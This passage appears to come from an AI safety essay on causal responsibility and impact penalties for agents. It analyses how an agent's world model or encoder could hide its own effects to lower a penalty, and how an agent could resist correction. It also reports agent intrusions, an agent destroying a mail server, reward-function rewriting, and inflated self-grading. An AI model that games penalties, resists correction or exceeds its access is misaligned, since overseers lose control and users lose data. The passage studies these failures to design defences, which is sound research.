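| GPT-5.6 Terra, direct prompting (2026) | 52.4 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, direct prompting (2026) | 46.0 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, direct prompting (2026) | 50.8 | 35.7 |

The last three rows of the table come from Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. Their percentages are consistent with a test set of about 63 short logs and 28 long ones, whereas Liao and colleagues used 126 and 58. If so, a single long log changes a score by 3.6 points, so the table doesn't show which of the 2026 methods is best. Even recent models miss about half of the decisive steps in short logs and most of those in long ones. They are better at naming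 the responsible agent, which Opus 5 did correctly in 82% of the long logs. In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), predictions made with a small, 7-billion-parameter model missed the decisive step by more than 30 steps in many of the long logs.

Liao and colleagues trace a failure backwards through the log, noting which step used information from which. They pick at most four candidate causes, and a language model judges whether repairing each one would have prevented the failure. They don't rerun the agents to check. If the model judges that several repairs would have worked, rules about responsibility that the developers wrote in advance determine which candidate to blame, for example the agent that wrote a bad plan or the agent that carried it out.

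Zheng and colleagues argue that a model's internal activity contains more information about failures than its answers do. They trained a simple classifier on that activity in a small Qwen model, and it found the decisive step in 47.6% of the short logs, while prompting the same model found it in at most 14.3%. But only the classifier learned from logs labelled by experts, so some of the gap may reflect what it learned about how those experts label errors.

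Attribution also depends on what the log records. Zheng and colleagues report that complete execution traces substantially improved attribution in another benchmark, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026). A log of only the agents' messages might not show that the job found no file at five.

### How responsible is each agent?

A yes-or-no verdict treats a voter who tipped a close election like one of many in a landslide. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a degree of responsibility in 2004, which Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews. If A is a cause of B, its degree is

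1/(N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before B depends on A in the but-for sense. If A is not a cause, its degree is 0. A candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. Five voters would have to switch to make it 6–5, at which point each remaining supporter's vote is decisive, so each of the 11 has degree 1/6. If the result had been 6–5 to begin with, each supporter would have had degree 1.

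The same reasoning covers any threshold. Suppose an outcome happens if at least k agents act, and m of them do. Before the outcome depends on any one of them, m − k others have to drop out, so each has degree

1/(m − k + 1).

The degree varies with the choice of variables, as the verdicts did. In the three-variable model of the file, k is 1 and m is 2, so the agent and the job each have degree 1/2. In the five-variable model, the loss depends on the agent once we hold SR at 0. SR is already 0, so N is 0 if we count only variables that must change from their actual values. The agent's degree rises to 1 and the job's falls to 0.

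Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected, given what it knew or ought to have known. If ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner and none of them knows which one of their rifles has live bullets, the marksman with live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each has degree of blame 1/10. An agent that had every reason to think no job was due would have a higher degree of blame for the file than its degree of responsibility in the three-variable model.

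Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, extend these ideas to teams that act over many steps, where each member sees only part of the situation. They translate the decision problem into a causal model, so the variables come from whoever specified the problem's states, observations and actions. They propose a definition of causation that takes more account of how agents' actions depend on each other, because some existing definitions gave counterintuitive causes. They also argue that an agent's degree of responsibility should reflect how many causes it takes part in, and that a measure of responsibility should consider whether agents can manipulate their own degree.

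### Seven hundred agents or one group?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Nobody knows what would have happened if fewer had joined, so the following illustration uses an invented threshold.

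Suppose the intrusion needed at least 350 agents, and the 500 that stayed out would have stayed out in any case. We can give each participant its own variable, or use one variable for each block of agents that act or stay out together.

| One variable for each | Number of variables | Needed for the intrusion | But-for cause? | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent | 700 | 350 | no | 1/351 |
| block of 100 | 7 | 4 | no | 1/4 |
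| block of 350 | 2 | 1 | no | 1/2 |
| group of 700 | 1 | 1 | yes | 1 |

The agents behave identically in every row. When each agent has its own variable, no agent is a but-for cause, and each has a degree of about 0.003. The group is a but-for cause with degree 1 if a single variable represents all the agents.

These results depend on the assumptions. Each agent would be a but-for cause with degree 1 if the intrusion had needed all 700, but would have degree 1/700 if a single agent had been enough. If the other 500 agents would have stepped in, even the group of 700 is not a but-for cause, because 500 is more than the 350 required. We would then need a variable that covers all 1,200.

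A group variable with only the values "all 700 took part" and "none did" cannot represent a case where 400 took part, although the agents could presumably have acted separately. A variable for the number of participants can represent that case, and the participation of all 700 would still be a but-for cause, since the number could have been 0. A two-valued variable is easier to defend if the question is about an operator who can only run all the agents or stop them all.

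We can also find a but-for cause without merging anything, by adding a variable for the operator's decision to run the agents, as we did earlier for the gang leader's order. If none of the agents would have acted without that decision, it is a but-for cause in all four models.

The counting matters a lot, though, for penalties on individual agents. If each agent's penalty is proportional to its degree of responsibility, adding 350 participants would cut the penalty for each of the original 700 almost in half, from 1/351 to 1/701 of the full amount, even though the original agents did nothing differently.

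## Could an agent come to use a world model in which its effects do not count as its own?

If a designer computes an agent's penalty from the agent's own world model, a change in that model could lower the penalty, just as adding participants lowered each agent's degree of responsibility. We can use the five-variable model of the drive as a reference and apply the same definition of cause to both models. The agent's deletion fails to register if it is a cause of the loss in the reference model but not in the agent's world model. Training or the agent's own choices could produce such a world model while the agent continues to delete files. This could happen without anyone intending it, and the model may still predict everything the agent needs for its task.

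### Four ways an effect can fail to register

**A mediator is missing.** Suppose the agent's world model has A, S and G but no variable for the job's removal of the file (SR). Under the modified HP definition, the agent's deletion is then only part of a cause, so a designer who penalises only events that are causes by themselves would not penalise the agent. The updated definition counts the deletion as a cause with or without SR.

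**The outcome is absent or too coarse.** A model that has G but not the hour of the loss can't show that the file vanished at noon rather than at five. If the model has no variable for the file, there is no outcome to test. Training may not correct this. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) considers two actions with visibly different results that the encoder represents by the same latent values. It shows that a predictor can still have zero error on this pair, because it can output those values for either action.

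**The model merges the agent's action with other events or treats it as background.** A model might have one variable V for "something removes the file", with G = V. V = 1 is a but-for cause of the loss, but V covers both the agent and the job, so the model does not attribute the loss to the agent. If the model treats the agent's command as part of the context, the command cannot be a cause under any version of the HP definition. A design such as *CF-JEPA* (2026), which separates what the agent can control from what it can't, could also misclassify effects. If the job removes most files, training might classify disappearing files as uncontrollable, and a penalty on controllable changes would miss the files the agent removes.

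**The baseline treats the agent's habits as normal.** Suppose the agent deleted a temporary file at noon on 95 of the last 100 days, and the designer learns the baseline from those records. The baseline probability that the file is gone by one o'clock is then 0.95. The deviation is 0.05 if the agent deletes today's file and 0.95 if it leaves the file alone, so the penalty for leaving the file is 19 times the penalty for deleting it. With the inaction baselines of Krakovna and colleagues, the deviation at one o'clock is instead 1 if the agent deletes the file and 0 if it doesn't.

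A normality ordering learned from the same kind of records can also prevent the agent's action from counting as a cause. Suppose the agent deletes a file every day and the job is due every day. What happened today is then entirely normal, but every witness for the deletion being a cause requires the agent to leave the file alone, which is less normal. With this ordering, the deletion is not a cause under the updated or the modified HP definition, even if the model includes SR. The same would be true if there were no job and the deletion were a but-for cause. An ordering based on company policy would avoid this problem, because an action that breaks a rule is still forbidden if the agent does it every day.

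### Models that keep only what reward depends on

A world model may leave out an effect simply because the agent's reward doesn't depend on it. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent with limited capacity should use it for what matters in planning. Such an agent evaluates a state s with an update of the form

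T v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)],

where a is the action its policy chooses, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, γ is a discount factor and v estimates the reward that will follow from each state. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions v, if they produce the same updates for all of them. Grimm and colleagues think this principle helps to explain the success of systems such as MuZero, which plans with a learned model.

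The update depends on the next state only through v. Suppose an agent earns reward for free disk space and can delete either a user's only copy of a report or a temporary file of the same size. Both deletions free the same amount of space, so v can be the same after either. If it is, a model that confuses the two results is value equivalent to the correct one, and the agent plans equally well with it.

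Ignoring irrelevant detail is meant to be an advantage. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that models of limited capacity can perform better when they learn this way. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that do machine-learning engineering. Its model predicts an action's reward before the action runs, and learns from the results of actions that agents have carried out.

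The model has less freedom if it has to support more plans. In an environment with 20 states and five actions, the transition probabilities have 1,900 degrees of freedom. If a model has to give correct updates for every policy and for only 10 independent functions v, Grimm and colleagues' bound leaves at most 1,000 of them open. With 20 independent functions, the model has to match the true probabilities.

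Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, tested how the training target affects what a model learns. The images in her main experiment combined four slowly changing quantities with a large distractor. When the model had to predict a single value that depended on all four quantities, a simple probe of its latent variables explained about 10% of the variance in those quantities. When it had to predict all four, the probe explained 76.5%. As the number of independent predictions varied from one to four, the model learned the same number of independent directions.

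A model can learn from other parts of training what the reward leaves out. Vakalis found that a model trained to reconstruct its images learned quantities that were visible in every frame, even when the reward was a single number. A model that reconstructs a listing of the drive would probably represent a missing file. SR is harder to learn, because the listing doesn't show that the job found nothing to remove. In another of her environments, the model could infer a hidden coefficient only from a pattern over time, and doing so would have reduced its prediction loss by about 0.3%. It did not learn the coefficient until she added a target for it. This was an exploratory analysis of one artificial environment, but a model could, for the same reason, miss a mediator that rarely departs from its usual equation.

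### Does competent planning require an accurate model?

One reply is that an agent with a distorted world model would plan badly, and so would fail long before its impact score became a concern. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who models a pistol as a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) supports this reply experimentally. Its method starts from an agent's estimates of future reward for several goals and searches for transition probabilities that would make those estimates consistent. Like the theorem of Richens and colleagues, this shows that the agent's competence encodes information about its environment. In a simulated two-jointed arm, four goals were enough to recover an accurate model. The agent had trained only to reach positions,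 but the recovered model was also good enough to plan movements to target velocities.

But the arm's velocity determines its next position, so even a reward for position depends indirectly on velocity. A reward for free disk space need not depend, now or later, on whose file the agent deletes. Letcher and colleagues also give the agent a set of states, so their method doesn't show that an agent would discover a missing mediator.

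*Not All Errors Matter* (2026) tests model errors that do not affect reward. An agent crosses a small grid through a door, and the state consists of 12 numbers, six of which have no influence on the reward or the relevant dynamics. When the researchers added noise to the model's predictions of those six numbers, the agent's path was indistinguishable from one planned with a perfect model. This is partly because the planner was designed to ignore those numbers, but an agent that plans only for reward could ignore a user's files in the same way.

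Planning can also succeed when a model gets the size of an effect wrong. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) restored simulators to the same starting state and compared the results of 300 action sequences with world models' predictions. They then tested two artificial corrections, one that gave the model the true pattern of differences between the actions but kept the predicted overall size, and another that corrected the size but kept the predicted pattern. Correcting the pattern led to better choices in all 12 combinations of model and task outside a block-moving task called Cube, where the comparison was inconclusive. A planner mainly has to rank its options, so it may do well with a model that understates all their effects, whereas an impact penalty depends on the size of those effects.

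The reply is therefore strongest for effects that matter to the agent's own goals, but an impact penalty is also supposed to cover effects that don't.

### Lowering the penalty by changing the encoder

Training itself could favour a model that hides the agent's effects. Suppose a designer trains the encoder and the agent together, with a penalty on changes in the latent variables. Let g be 1 if the file is missing at one o'clock and 0 if it is still there, and let the encoder represent this as z = wg, where w is an adjustable weight that starts at 1. If the agent deletes a file that would otherwise still be there, the penalty is

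β(w · 1 − w · 0)² = βw².

Training can lower this penalty by discouraging the deletion or by reducing w. The gradient with respect to w is 2βw, so if β is 5 and the step size is 0.01, each step multiplies w by 0.9. After 50 steps, the penalty is about 0.003% of its initial value, even if the agent deletes the file every time.

A reward for accurate representation would counteract this. If training also minimises λ(1 − w)², the best value of w is λ/(λ + β). With λ = 1 and β = 5, w is 1/6 and the penalty is 1/36 of its original size. With λ = 45 and the same β, w is 0.9 and 81% of the penalty remains. But if λ is fixed, a designer who increases β to prevent more side effects also pushes the encoder towards a smaller w.

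No published experiment seems to train an encoder against an impact penalty, so the closest evidence comes from other losses. Min and colleagues found that a model trained without the usual safeguard against constant encodings had a prediction error about four orders of magnitude lower, but succeeded less often on every task. *SJEPA* (2026) analyses a penalty on complicated dynamics and proves that, without constraints on the representation, training can satisfy it by giving every observation the same encoding, which makes the dynamics simple because nothing in the model ever changes. Training could satisfy an impact penalty in a similar way, since an agent has no measured impact in a model where nothing changes.

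Even an ordinary prediction loss can make a model understate what the agent does. Min and colleagues compare the predicted differences between actions with the actual ones. Let c measure how well their directions agree, from −1 to 1, and let g now stand for the predicted size divided by the actual size. The error, relative to the size of the actual differences, is

Q = 1 + g² − 2gc.

If c is 0.5, predicting differences of the right size (g = 1) gives an error of 1, but predicting differences half as large gives 0.75. If c is 0, the error is lowest when the model predicts that the choice of action makes no difference. A model that is often wrong about the effects of the agent's actions can therefore reduce its error by predicting smaller effects.

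### Inverse dynamics and frozen models

Developers already have ways to stop encodings from becoming constant. In *Sensorimotor World Models*, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) train another network to infer the agent's action from the encodings before and after it. If the encodings never changed, that network's best guess would be the average action. Suppose deleting a file is coded as 1, leaving it alone is coded as 0, and the two are equally common. If the encodings are the same after either action, the best guess is 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25. Training therefore favours encodings that distinguish the two actions.

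But the encodings only have to identify the action, and a line in the drive's log could do that even if they contained nothing about the file. This kind of training can also discard things that the agent doesn't control. When Ivashkov and colleagues tested it on images of moving dots, the number of directions in which the encodings varied matched the number the agent could control, even when another dot moved randomly by itself. The scheduled job on the drive resembles that dot. If the model loses the job as a variable and treats the job's deletion of the file as a fixed circumstance, the agent's deletion no longer counts as a cause of the file being gone by evening, even under the updated HP definition.

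A more direct safeguard is to compute the penalty with a separate model that the agent's training can't change. Turner and colleagues did something similar in SafeLife, where they finished training the encoder before they introduced the penalty. This keeps the penalty from influencing what the encoder learns, but it doesn't restore anything the encoder had already left out. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that side effects in these experiments tended to increase with the number of training environments, and suggests that a single latent number may not be enough to represent many environments. The penalty still helped at every number of environments tested.

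The agent can also learn to exploit what a frozen model leaves out. For example, the robot in the living room broke the vase when the encoder represented only brightness. Freezing only the encoder is not enough if the predictor keeps learning. In one experiment by Min and colleagues, further training with a frozen encoder reduced the total error of long-range predictions but increased the relative error in the differences between actions. If the designer freezes the whole model, it will become outdated when administrators install new software. Retraining it on the agent's records could then make the agent's habits part of the baseline.

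### Could an agent choose a model that excuses it?

An agent that can edit its own code might be able to replace its world model deliberately. The argument that it might want to do so resembles a thought experiment in Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). In it, a "delusion box" sits between an agent and the rest of its environment, and the agent can program the box to change its own observations. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent that maximises reward would make the box show the highest possible reward. An agent with a goal would make it show observations that count as success, and an agent that tries to predict its observations would make them predictable. They also argue that an agent that seeks knowledge would not keep using the box, because the box's output would teach it nothing about the world outside.

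For the reward-maximising agent, let P be the probability that the box exists and r̄ the expected reward without using it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least P, while not using it is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is 2/3 if r̄ is 0.5. By the same reasoning, an agent that is penalised for every change it observes could use the box to show itself an undisturbed drive.

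The delusion box changes the agent's observations but not its world model. In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed basing rewards on the agent's beliefs about the world rather than its observations, so that it would gain nothing by deceiving its sensors. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the reward then depends on how the model encodes those beliefs. Suppose the agent is 90% confident that it destroyed a file somebody needed. Its model stores this as (0.9, 0.1), and the penalty is five times the first number, or 4.5. If a new model stores these probabilities in the opposite order, the penalty falls to 0.5, although neither the drive nor the agent's beliefs about it have changed. Renaming the variables preserved HP verdicts only because we translated the outcome too, whereas the penalty here is still calculated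 from the first number.

The case for this kind of deliberate change rests on argument so far, as there appears to be no published experiment in which an agent alters its own world model to lower its impact score. The nearest experiments concern agents that influence their own evaluation. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small language models to do a task and then grade their own answers. For summaries, the grades exceeded the measured quality by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they determined the reward, and by about 0.55 when they did not affect it. The models learned to report higher grades when the reward depended on them, but the experiment did not test whether the models' representation of the summaries had changed.

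*Forage V2* (2026) describes something closer to a convenient choice of variables. An agent had to collect items and judge how complete its collection was. It treated the items it had found as the full set, and reported 100% coverage when it had found 15.9% of the items. The agent was mistaken about the outcome, and there is no evidence that it chose this definition of the full set to score better.

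Language models sometimes interfere with the code that evaluates them. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models tasks with possible shortcuts, such as tampering with evaluation functions. The models took shortcuts in 0% to 13.9% of cases. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which models trained on tasks that were increasingly easy to exploit sometimes rewrote their own reward functions. They did so in fewer than 1% of cases in new environments, but further training did not eliminate the behaviour. These results make it more plausible that an agent would alter a world model it could edit, but changing an evaluation script is much simpler than finding a representation that hides an effect.

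### Judging a new model by current goals

An agent need not want a world model in which its effects don't count as its own if it judges the change by its current goals. Suppose deleting a file earns 3 points and carries a penalty of 5, and the agent will have ten opportunities to do it. With its current model, the agent would delete nothing and score 0. With a new model that hides the effect, it would delete all ten files and incur no penalty, but by its current goals those deletions would score −20.

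| How the agent compares the two plans | Keep the model | Change the model |
|---|---|---|
| By the scores it would later receive | 0 | 30 |
| By its current model, allowing for its later choices to change | 0 | −20 |
| By its current model, assuming its later choices stay the same | 0 | 0 |

Only an agent that maximises the scores it will later receive has a reason to change the model. An agent that uses its current model and foresees the ten deletions has a reason to keep that model. If the agent ignores how changing the model would affect its later choices, it has no reason to influence the model either way. Everitt and colleagues reach the last two conclusions for agents whose rewards depend on their beliefs, assuming that the reward function is fixed and that the predictive model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

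This is a good reply if designers can build such an agent, but it addresses only the agent's motives. Ordinary training could still change the agent's world model. Everitt and colleagues also note that the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly.

The reply also assumes that the current model registers the effect. Suppose SR is already missing from that model, and the designer uses the modified HP definition to penalise only events that are causes by themselves. The agent expects to earn 30 points from the ten deletions. If engineers add SR, the penalty will apply and the agent will stop deleting files. If the agent foresees this change in its choices and judges the correction by its current model, it expects to lose 30 points and has a reason to resist the correction.

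## How can impact be judged without relying on the agent's own variables?

The designer can compute the penalty from variables that the agent doesn't supply. One reason to do so is that the agent may have a reason to resist corrections to its world model. Another is that it may not know its own effects. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that destroyed its own mail server to protect a secret it was keeping for someone other than its owner, when it could have asked that person to change a password. According to the paper, the agent didn't realise that its owner would also lose the use of the server. A penalty based on the agent's own predictions would probably have missed that loss.

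### Variables from people or from a separate model

People can choose the variables themselves or train a separate model to supply them. Some developers already keep an agent's vocabulary outside the agent. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system called LAMP, in which a planner, a builder and a verifier share one ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate. According to the survey, an ontology can make goals and constraints explicit and checkable, but it can't determine which values a system should adopt.

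With an outside list, the agent can't lower its penalty by changing its encoder. But somebody has to write the list and keep it up to date. The main objection is that the agent may know of effects that the list leaves out, and the penalty can then make it more likely to cause them.

Suppose the only protected variable is whether a file is on the drive. The agent gains 3 points for freeing the file's space and loses 5 for removing the file. Deleting it therefore scores −2, which is worse than the 0 for leaving it alone. Overwriting the file with an empty one of the same name also frees the space but avoids the penalty, so it scores 3. Without the penalty, the agent would have no reason to prefer overwriting to deleting. The user loses the contents either way, and may take longer to notice an empty file than a missing one.

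A variable for the file's contents would fix this case, but an agent that knows the drive better than the designer does could find another gap. If the agent's model predicts something observable, such as users' complaints, better than the supplied model does, the supplied model is probably missing something, though the comparison doesn't show what.

### Auditing a model for missing mediators

Evident Mediation, McDonald's requirement that a model include every partial mediator, suggests a check to run before trusting a model's verdicts. An auditor takes two variables from the model, proposes an event that might partially mediate between them, and tests the proposal by experiment. For the job's removal of the file (SR), three runs are enough if the job is due each time:

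| Agent deletes at noon | Lock against the job | Job removes the file | File gone by evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no | yes |
| no | yes | no | no |

The first two runs show that SR depends on the agent. The first and third show that the loss depends on SR when the agent does nothing. The last two show that the loss depends on the agent when the job removes nothing. SR is therefore a partial mediator, and a model without it fails the audit.

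On a day when the job isn't due to run, it removes nothing whatever the agent does, so the same experiment would find no mediator. The auditor has to vary the other variables too. McDonald notes that some variables partially mediate only once another variable is in the model, so the audit must also start again after each addition. A model with 10 variables and 50 candidate events has 45 pairs of variables and 2,250 combinations of pair and event to check. At three runs each, that is 6,750 runs before the auditor varies anything else. This may be practical on a copy of a shared drive, but not on a company's live payment system.

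Ordinary records are a poor substitute for these experiments. Cintron (2026) revisits the problem of equivalent models in psychology, where researchers often use three variables to study mediation. Different causal models can imply the same statistical independences, which then can't be used to tell the models apart. With a partial mediator, all three variables are directly connected, and all six causal orderings are equivalent in this sense. Timestamps can rule out some orderings, but not the possibility that an administrator's decision affected both the agent and the job.

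An auditor who needs candidate events might get them from the agent's own model, but the agent might leave out the important ones if a correction would reduce its reward. Passing the audit also doesn't guarantee a sensible verdict. In the railway model, for example, adding the required mediator made the engineer a cause of the train's arrival.

### Judging over several models

A designer who doesn't trust any single model can apply the same definition to several models and combine the verdicts. The two errors that matter here are penalising an agent the designer wants to clear (a false alarm) and clearing one the designer wants to penalise (a missed effect).

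To compare the errors, we need a second case. In our original example, the early agent deletes the file at noon, and a scheduled job would have deleted it at five. In the second case, the job deletes the file at noon, and the late agent's delete command at five finds nothing. Suppose the designer wants to penalise the early agent and clear the late one.

The table uses three models. The coarse one has only A, S and G. The mediated one adds AR and SR, and its equations follow the order of events, so in the late agent's case SR = S and AR = A ∧ ¬SR. The time-valued one replaces G with H, the hour of the loss, and the effect to be explained is the file vanishing at noon. An event counts as a cause only if it is one by itself. For the weighted rule, the coarse model has weight 0.2, the mediated model 0.5 and the time-valued model 0.3. The designer penalises the agent if the models in which it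 counts as a cause have a total weight of at least 0.5.

| Model or rule | Early agent, updated HP | Late agent, updated HP | Early agent, modified HP | Late agent, modified HP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | cause | cause | no | no |
| Mediated | cause | no | cause | no |
| Time-valued | cause | no | cause | no |
| Cause in any model | penalise | **false alarm** | penalise | clear |
| Cause in all models | penalise | clear | **missed effect** | clear |
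| Weighted rule | penalise (1.0) | clear (0.2) | penalise (0.8) | clear (0) |

The better of the two simple rules depends on the definition of causation. Under the updated definition, the coarse model gives too many causes, and counting only those that appear in every model corrects this. Under the modified definition, the coarse model gives too few, so it is better to count a cause that appears in any model.

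Adding one bad model can make either the "all" rule or the "any" rule give the wrong answer. If a developer adds a model that treats the job as background, the early agent is no longer a cause in every model, so the "all" rule doesn't count it as a cause under either definition. The "any" rule fails if someone adds a model with a variable for the job deleting a file that the agent was not going to delete. This variable is the mirror image of N, and it makes even the late agent a cause under both definitions. The weighted rule still gives the right answers after either addition if the new model has a weight of 0.1 and the other weights shrink in proportion. The early agent's lowest total is then 0.72, and the late agent's highest is 0.28.

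But somebody has to choose the weights, and equal weights would give the most influence to whoever submits the most models. With the three models in the table, the late agent's total under the updated definition is 1/3. Two more versions of the coarse model would raise it to 3/5 and cause a false alarm. Under the modified definition, the same two additions would lower the early agent's total from 2/3 to 2/5, so the rule would miss that agent.

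A larger set of models helps most when their errors are independent. Suppose each of five models has a 10% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing an effect:

| Rule | False alarms | Missed effects |
|---|---|---|
| Cause in any model | 41% | 0.001% |
| Cause in all models | 0.001% | 41% |
| Cause in at least three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Models are unlikely to be independent if engineers build them from the same documentation or train them on the same records. If all five omit SR, a majority vote will repeat the error of a single model. Including models from the user and the administrator as well as the developer should help, because these parties are less likely to leave out the same variables.

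### Asking the agent what it knows

Another approach is to keep the agent's knowledge and translate it into variables that people understand. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that uses it to find actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras so that they showed happy people whatever was happening. The model may contain information about the tampering even though the predicted images don't show it. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is to train the system to report such information honestly.

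In the file example, the designer might ask the agent, "Did the job remove the file?" An honest agent would report its best estimate. Another agent might give the answer that the designer's checks would mark as correct. If the designer checks the answers against the drive's log, the two agents will give different answers only when the log is wrong, which may not happen until training is over.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that feedback on behaviour can't rule out the second kind of agent. They call an agent robustly capable if it makes the best possible decisions, by the standard of its training objective, under every change of conditions considered. Their theorem covers training methods that favour none of the agents that are robustly capable on the training conditions over the others. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during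 training but would make some under other conditions, such a method may still produce an agent that imitates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent imitates the evaluator.

The theorem shows that honesty isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't show that dishonesty is likely. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine an agent's internal activity, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as a source of feedback. However, they assume that the agent and its developers use the same variables, and they consider only questions about the values of those variables. Whether the agent caused the loss is a question about causal structure, so the theorem doesn't cover it. If the agent has no variable that corresponds to SR, it isn't even clear what an honest answer about SR would be.

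### When the agent's ontology changes

That mismatch can also arise after a designer has specified a penalty. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent whose goal is defined over the states of its model, or ontology. If the agent adopts a new ontology, the old goal may no longer be well defined. For example, a goal about the movement of atoms needs reinterpreting if the agent's new physics doesn't treat atoms as basic objects.

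De Blanc's solution is a map φ from each state in the agent's new model to a probability distribution over states in its old model. The agent evaluates a new state by averaging its old utility function over that distribution. A computer searches for φ and a second map in the other direction, so that each model can reproduce the other's predictions about what actions do and what the sensors show.

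In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns there are five. The best result from ten runs of the search matched the two ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one. The middle location had no single counterpart, so the map divided it almost equally between the second and third old locations. The goal translated correctly, since only the new right-hand end had a utility of 1.

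A penalty might not translate as well. If the designer had penalised standing in the third of the old four locations, the agent would receive the full penalty in the fourth of the new five and about half of it in the middle one. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large ontologies. The method also matches states by what the sensors show and how the states respond to actions. If a forged directory listing looks and behaves like a real one in everything the model tracks, the map could match a state where the file is deleted to one where it still exists.

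### When is translation guaranteed?

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure that its latent variable is a function of another agent's, without knowing what that other variable is. In their setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions.

- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
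- **Redundancy:** either observation alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Mediation here is a statistical condition, so Λ need not lie on a causal path between X₁ and X₂. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately natural. We can estimate it from either of two separate regions, and once we know it, learning the details of one region gives us almost no further information about the other.

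The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same joint probabilities to X₁ and X₂, and that each agent's latent variable satisfies mediation. Under these assumptions, Alice's latent variable Λ is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's if and only if Λ is also redundant, meaning that X₁ alone determines it and so does X₂ alone. If Λ is redundant, it is part of what X₁ and X₂ have in common, all of which must pass through Bob's latent variable. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, so Alice has a guarantee only if each of them determines Λ.

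The result also holds approximately. In a worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether the median is heads or tails, then repeats the process. The two medians usually agree. Knowing the second set of flips leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

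If the shared drive's log and a separate server's log both record which program removed the file, that fact is redundant across the two logs. Any agent whose latent variables explain everything the logs have in common must then have latent variables that determine it. This is not guaranteed if only one log records the fact, or if the agent never learned to predict the logs, as with an agent whose world model keeps only what affects its reward.

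Even when the theorem applies, it doesn't provide a way to find the function, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that matching words to latent variables is still hard. A variable can also be a function of the agent's variables without being one of them. The job's status S, for instance, was a function of A and R, yet the model with A and R gave a different cause for the loss. It would be safer to translate only the values of the agent's variables and put them into a model whose equations people have tested.

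These results from 2025 and 2026 are proofs and worked examples, and neither paper tests its claims on trained agents. Some earlier work, such as *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023), is experimental, and Friedl and colleagues call for more tests on models with hidden knowledge. Evidence on whether AI systems learn human concepts is mixed. Wentworth and Lorell point to interpretable structure inside neural networks and signs that different networks converge on similar representations. But the orbital models that Vafa and colleagues tested in 2025 may have had no force variable to translate.

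### Measuring total effects on protected outcomes

A designer could also stop asking what the agent caused. Instead, the designer chooses a few outcomes to protect and measures the agent's total effect on each. If Yₖ = 1 means that a user can open the file at time k, the loss at that time is

P(Yₖ = 1 if the agent does nothing) − P(Yₖ = 1 if the agent acts).

Unlike attainable utility preservation, this measures what users lose rather than what the agent could still achieve. Like a penalty on G alone, it doesn't change when a modeller adds SR or N, but using several outcomes recovers some of the detail that a single one would hide. *Causal mediation* (2016) recommends thinking about mediation in terms of several outcomes together, and gives the example of a road-safety plan that might affect crashes, injuries, serious injuries and deaths. For the file, two times are enough to show what the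 early deletion did:

| Situation when the agent deletes at noon | Loss at three o'clock | Loss the next morning |
|---|---|---|
| No job is due | 1 | 1 |
| A job is certain to run at five | 1 | 0 |
| A job has a 90% chance of running at five | 1 | 0.1 |
| A job is certain to run at noon too | 0 | 0 |

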